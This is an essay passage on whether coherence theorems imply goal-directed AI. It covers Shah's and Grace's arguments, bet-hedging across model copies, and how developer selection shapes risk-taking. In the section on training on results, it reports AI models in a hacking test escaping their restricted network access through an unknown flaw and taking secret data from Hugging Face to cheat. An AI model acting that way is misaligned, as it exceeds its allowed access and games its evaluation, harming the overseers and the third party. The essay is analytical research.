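The construction needs a small change if the agent's actions can affect how long it runs. Suppose the twitching robot's battery lasts ten steps. The robot collects 10 units of utility by twitching until the battery dies. If it spent the first step plugging itself in, it could twitch for another 99 steps and collect 99. Plugging in would therefore maximise utility, but the robot never does it. A commenter on Shah's essay proposed fixing this by giving the agent no utility for the rest of its history once it departs from its policy.

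Shah concludes that the theorems alone do not show that intelligent systems will pursue goals. He leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly agrees with Shah but considers the issue more complex than Shah suggests.

Bales uses the same kind of construction to reject the third premise. He argues that the premise is informative only if we restrict the utility functions that an AI system might have, for example by assuming that they will be simple or by studying how current training methods shape a system's goals. Unlike the twitching robot, a system that gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on when or where, has a reason to gather resources and keep itself running. But once we know this much about a system's goals, we may learn more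 from them than from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

We must also restrict the probabilities, because a utility function doesn't determine behaviour if the probabilities are free to vary. For example, a bet-hedging animal's choices fit a utility equal to its own number of offspring if we alter the probabilities as Grafen does, so that the animal treats an even chance of a good year as a one-in-five chance.

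A useful utility function also describes behaviour compactly. With 1,000 outcomes there are 499,500 pairs to choose between, but a utility function describes all those choices with only 1,000 numbers, and the theorem extends it to every lottery over the same outcomes. Shah's function has an entry for every history, so it is as long as the policy it describes. Expected log growth is a single formula that gives the best share of risk-takers for any payoffs and odds.

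### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's construction concerns what is possible, whereas we want to know what is likely. Coherence can make some behaviours more common than others without ruling any out.

Her other reply is that a system can look coherent without being coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and pays $2 more to add morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they first had for $5. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes that exact sequence of deals. But if it actually wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change even if an observer can make its choices look coherent.

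Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, and the other is deadlocked over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we should expect the second to drive off eventually. Similarly, real conflicts inside a system can lead to later changes in its behaviour.

She also expects reform to leave systems much as they were, but less wasteful. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to start valuing a particular sequence of trades, or something unrelated to the balls. Because inconsistent systems partly undo their own work, more consistent ones should pursue their goals more effectively.

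According to Grace, the pressure can act in three ways. An incoherent agent may reform itself, be reformed by its makers or a selection process, or be outcompeted by coherent agents. She works out only self-reform in detail and expects the other two to be similar.

Self-reform can eliminate bet-hedging even when competition favours it. In the running example, suppose the members of an evenly split lineage noticed that tossing coins did not maximise their own expected offspring, and reformed themselves to maximise it. They would all take the risky option, and the lineage's long-run growth rate would fall from 1.25 to 1. Competition would then favour lineages that had not reformed. Grace's conclusion still holds for agents that already care about the quantity that selection favours.

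Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. She notes that people still violate the axioms in Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. One critic of her essay argued that we first need an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, beyond the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour. The critic saw this as the main gap, which a better argument about probabilities would not fill.

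### Training on results

In an online exchange about Shah's argument in the second half of 2026, one commenter objected that training removes preferences like the twitching robot's, even though they are easy to imagine. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a good grade, and the grade usually depends on results. A system that trades an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, paying a penny for each trade, will get a worse grade than one that keeps its pennies. The commenter said that natural selection removes such preferences from organisms too, and cited a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as evidence that training has this effect.

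According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that several of its models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and obtained secret information there that they could use to cheat. Hugging Face counted many thousands of separate actions. So long a chain of actions is much easier to explain as the pursuit of a good score than as the result of a taste for each separate move.

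Another commenter replied that the argument must show first that AI systems care about outcomes, and then that competent systems that care about outcomes will be dangerous. Training on results is a good reason to believe the first claim, but this is a premise about how developers train AI, and no theorem about consistent preferences implies it.

The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers trading on a pretend stock market who didn't care about the money and only wanted prices to match their favourite numbers. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that people who followed consistent procedures would then do most of the trading.

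That answer is right about markets, but it supports the two-part view. Success in a market is measured in money, whatever the students want, much as success under natural selection is measured in descendants. Markets also select for more than consistency. Breiman's results on the Kelly rule show that a trader who maximises expected log wealth will almost certainly pull ahead of one with an essentially different strategy, even if both have consistent preferences. So selection can supply the restriction on utility functions that Bales asked for, provided we know how success is measured.

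### A model and its copies

The coherence argument treats an AI system as a single agent, but developers usually run many copies of a model at once. The copies share the same weights, the numbers set by training, so if one copy has a mistaken belief, they probably all do.

Suppose each copy must choose between a routine method that produces 1 unit of useful work and an untested one that produces either 4 units or 1/4, depending on whether an assumption that all the copies make is true. Suppose also that the work pays for the computers, so the number of copies in the next round is proportional to the total output of this one. The copies then form a lineage with the same numbers as the running example, and it grows fastest if half of them use the untested method. They don't need to coordinate, because language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so each copy can randomise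 independently.

Copies that work on different tasks will share only some of their errors. Suppose each copy that uses the untested method succeeds with probability q in a good round and 1 − q in a bad round. Each copy still has an even chance of success overall, and the correlation between the results of two such copies is (2q − 1)².

| q | Correlation between copies | Best share using the untested method | Long-run growth rate |
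|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 2.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% | 1.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 100% | 1.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 71% | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.25 |

With these payoffs, mixing is best for the lineage only if the correlation between the copies' errors is above about 0.68. Below that, a copy that maximises its own expected output also does what is best for the lineage, so the two goals conflict only if the copies share most of their errors.

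Mixing also fails if one copy's mistake can harm the others. McNamara's model excludes this, but if some copies of a model failed badly, a developer might withdraw most of the copies, including ones that had played safe. Suppose the whole lineage shrinks to a quarter in a bad round if any member used the untested method. An evenly split lineage is then multiplied by 2.5 in good rounds and 0.25 in bad ones, so its long-run rate is about 0.79, which is worse than the rate of 1 for either pure policy. With such a developer, a lineage avoids these losses only if all its members play safe.

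### Which agent the argument describes

A critic might say that treating the lineage as the agent is as empty as Shah's construction. Tossing a coin between two methods does not maximise a copy's expected output, so the theorist saves the theory by finding something else that the coin toss maximises. If the theorist may always do this, the theory predicts nothing about the copy, because it would be consistent with the copy always using the untested method or never using it.

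This criticism fails if the lineage must maximise expected log growth. When the copies share all their errors, only an even split does that, as with animals, whereas Shah's utility function would fit any split.

The description yields predictions about a single copy, though someone could object that its content concerns the lineage and not the single AI system. The copy should toss its own coin and refuse an offer to let one toss decide for everyone. It should also care whether other copies share its errors. If it had to choose one method for the whole lineage, it might have to pick a method with independent risks over one with shared risks, even though the second stochastically dominates the first in terms of the copy's own output, as in Robson's example.

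The coherence argument would lead us to expect the opposite of these predictions from a copy that cares about its own output, so the objection is correct. As in biology, ranking policies by lineage growth does not give any member of the lineage a goal. After its coin comes up "routine", a copy that can reason about its choice will stick to the result only if it cares about the lineage or if training has fixed the habit firmly enough.

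The lineage view also has content only if one specifies the unit of selection before looking at the behaviour. Imagine a developer with two models, one of which always uses the routine method and the other always the untested one. If the developer gives each model half of all copies at the start of every round, the total number of copies grows at the best rate of 1.25. If a lineage is all the copies of one model, this behaviour refutes the claim that each lineage maximises its log growth, because neither model mixes its choices, but if the lineage is everything the developer runs, the same behaviour confirms the claim. A theorist who could choose between these definitions after seeing the behaviour could explain nearly anything.

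### How the measure of success changes the prediction

In biology, the arithmetic of reproduction determines how success accumulates, but AI developers have more choice over this. In the running example, different ways of selecting models favour very different proportions of risky choices.

| What the developer keeps | Share of risky choices it favours |
|---|---|
| The model with the highest average result over many trials | 100% |
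| Copies in proportion to their results, round after round | 50% |
| The highest average among models whose total never falls below half in one round | 67% |
| The model with the best result in a single round | 100% after a good round, 0% after a bad one |

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model to maximise expected reward, which corresponds to the first row if the reward is a copy's output. It therefore doesn't favour hedging, even if the model's copies share every error. This training would tend to produce the expected-utility maximiser that the coherence argument predicts, with utility equal to reward. Hedging could arise only from the way copies multiply between rounds, in proportion to their success.

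If a developer keeps only the winner of a single round, the even split never survives against both pure policies. In a good round, the model that always gambles beats it by 4 to 2.5, and in a bad round, the model that always plays safe beats it by 1 to 0.625. Luck alone determines whether the winner looks like a consistent risk-taker or a consistently cautious agent.

The shape of the utility function also matters for safety. Suppose a system could take a gamble with a 10% chance of multiplying its resources by 100 and a 90% chance of leaving it with a tenth of them. A system with utility proportional to resources would accept, because the gamble multiplies its resources by about ten in expectation. A system with logarithmic utility would refuse, because repeated gambles would typically shrink its resources to about a fifth each time. Only the first system would accept these odds for a small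 chance of great power, although both maximise expected utility and neither can be money-pumped.

The coherence argument still has some content if we redefine outcomes in terms of lineages, but most of that content comes from selection. To predict what a copy will do, we need to know what multiplies, how the developer or the market measures success, and how far the copies share their errors, none of which follows from the axioms.

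### Testing for bet-hedging in AI

No one seems to have directly tested for bet-hedging in a population of AI models under selection. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that trained models pursue results, but it does not show how they would choose between independent and shared risks. An agent that maximised its own expected score and a member of a bet-hedging lineage might both have searched for the solutions.

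One experiment could adapt the design that Oprea and Robalino used with people. Researchers would keep each copy's own odds fixed, vary only whether the other copies shared the result, and let the number of copies grow in proportion to their output. With the payoffs above, selection should favour the untested method for every copy until the correlation reached about 0.68. As the correlation rose further, the favoured share of copies using that method should fall to one half. If the researchers also told each copy whether it shared the risk, they could see whether it adjusted its choice or followed an inherited rule.

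The experiment would need many rounds. When the copies share all their errors, a lineage that always gambles has a 50% chance of being larger than an evenly split one after three rounds. If developers replace their models after only a few rounds, luck rather than long-run growth may decide which ones survive.
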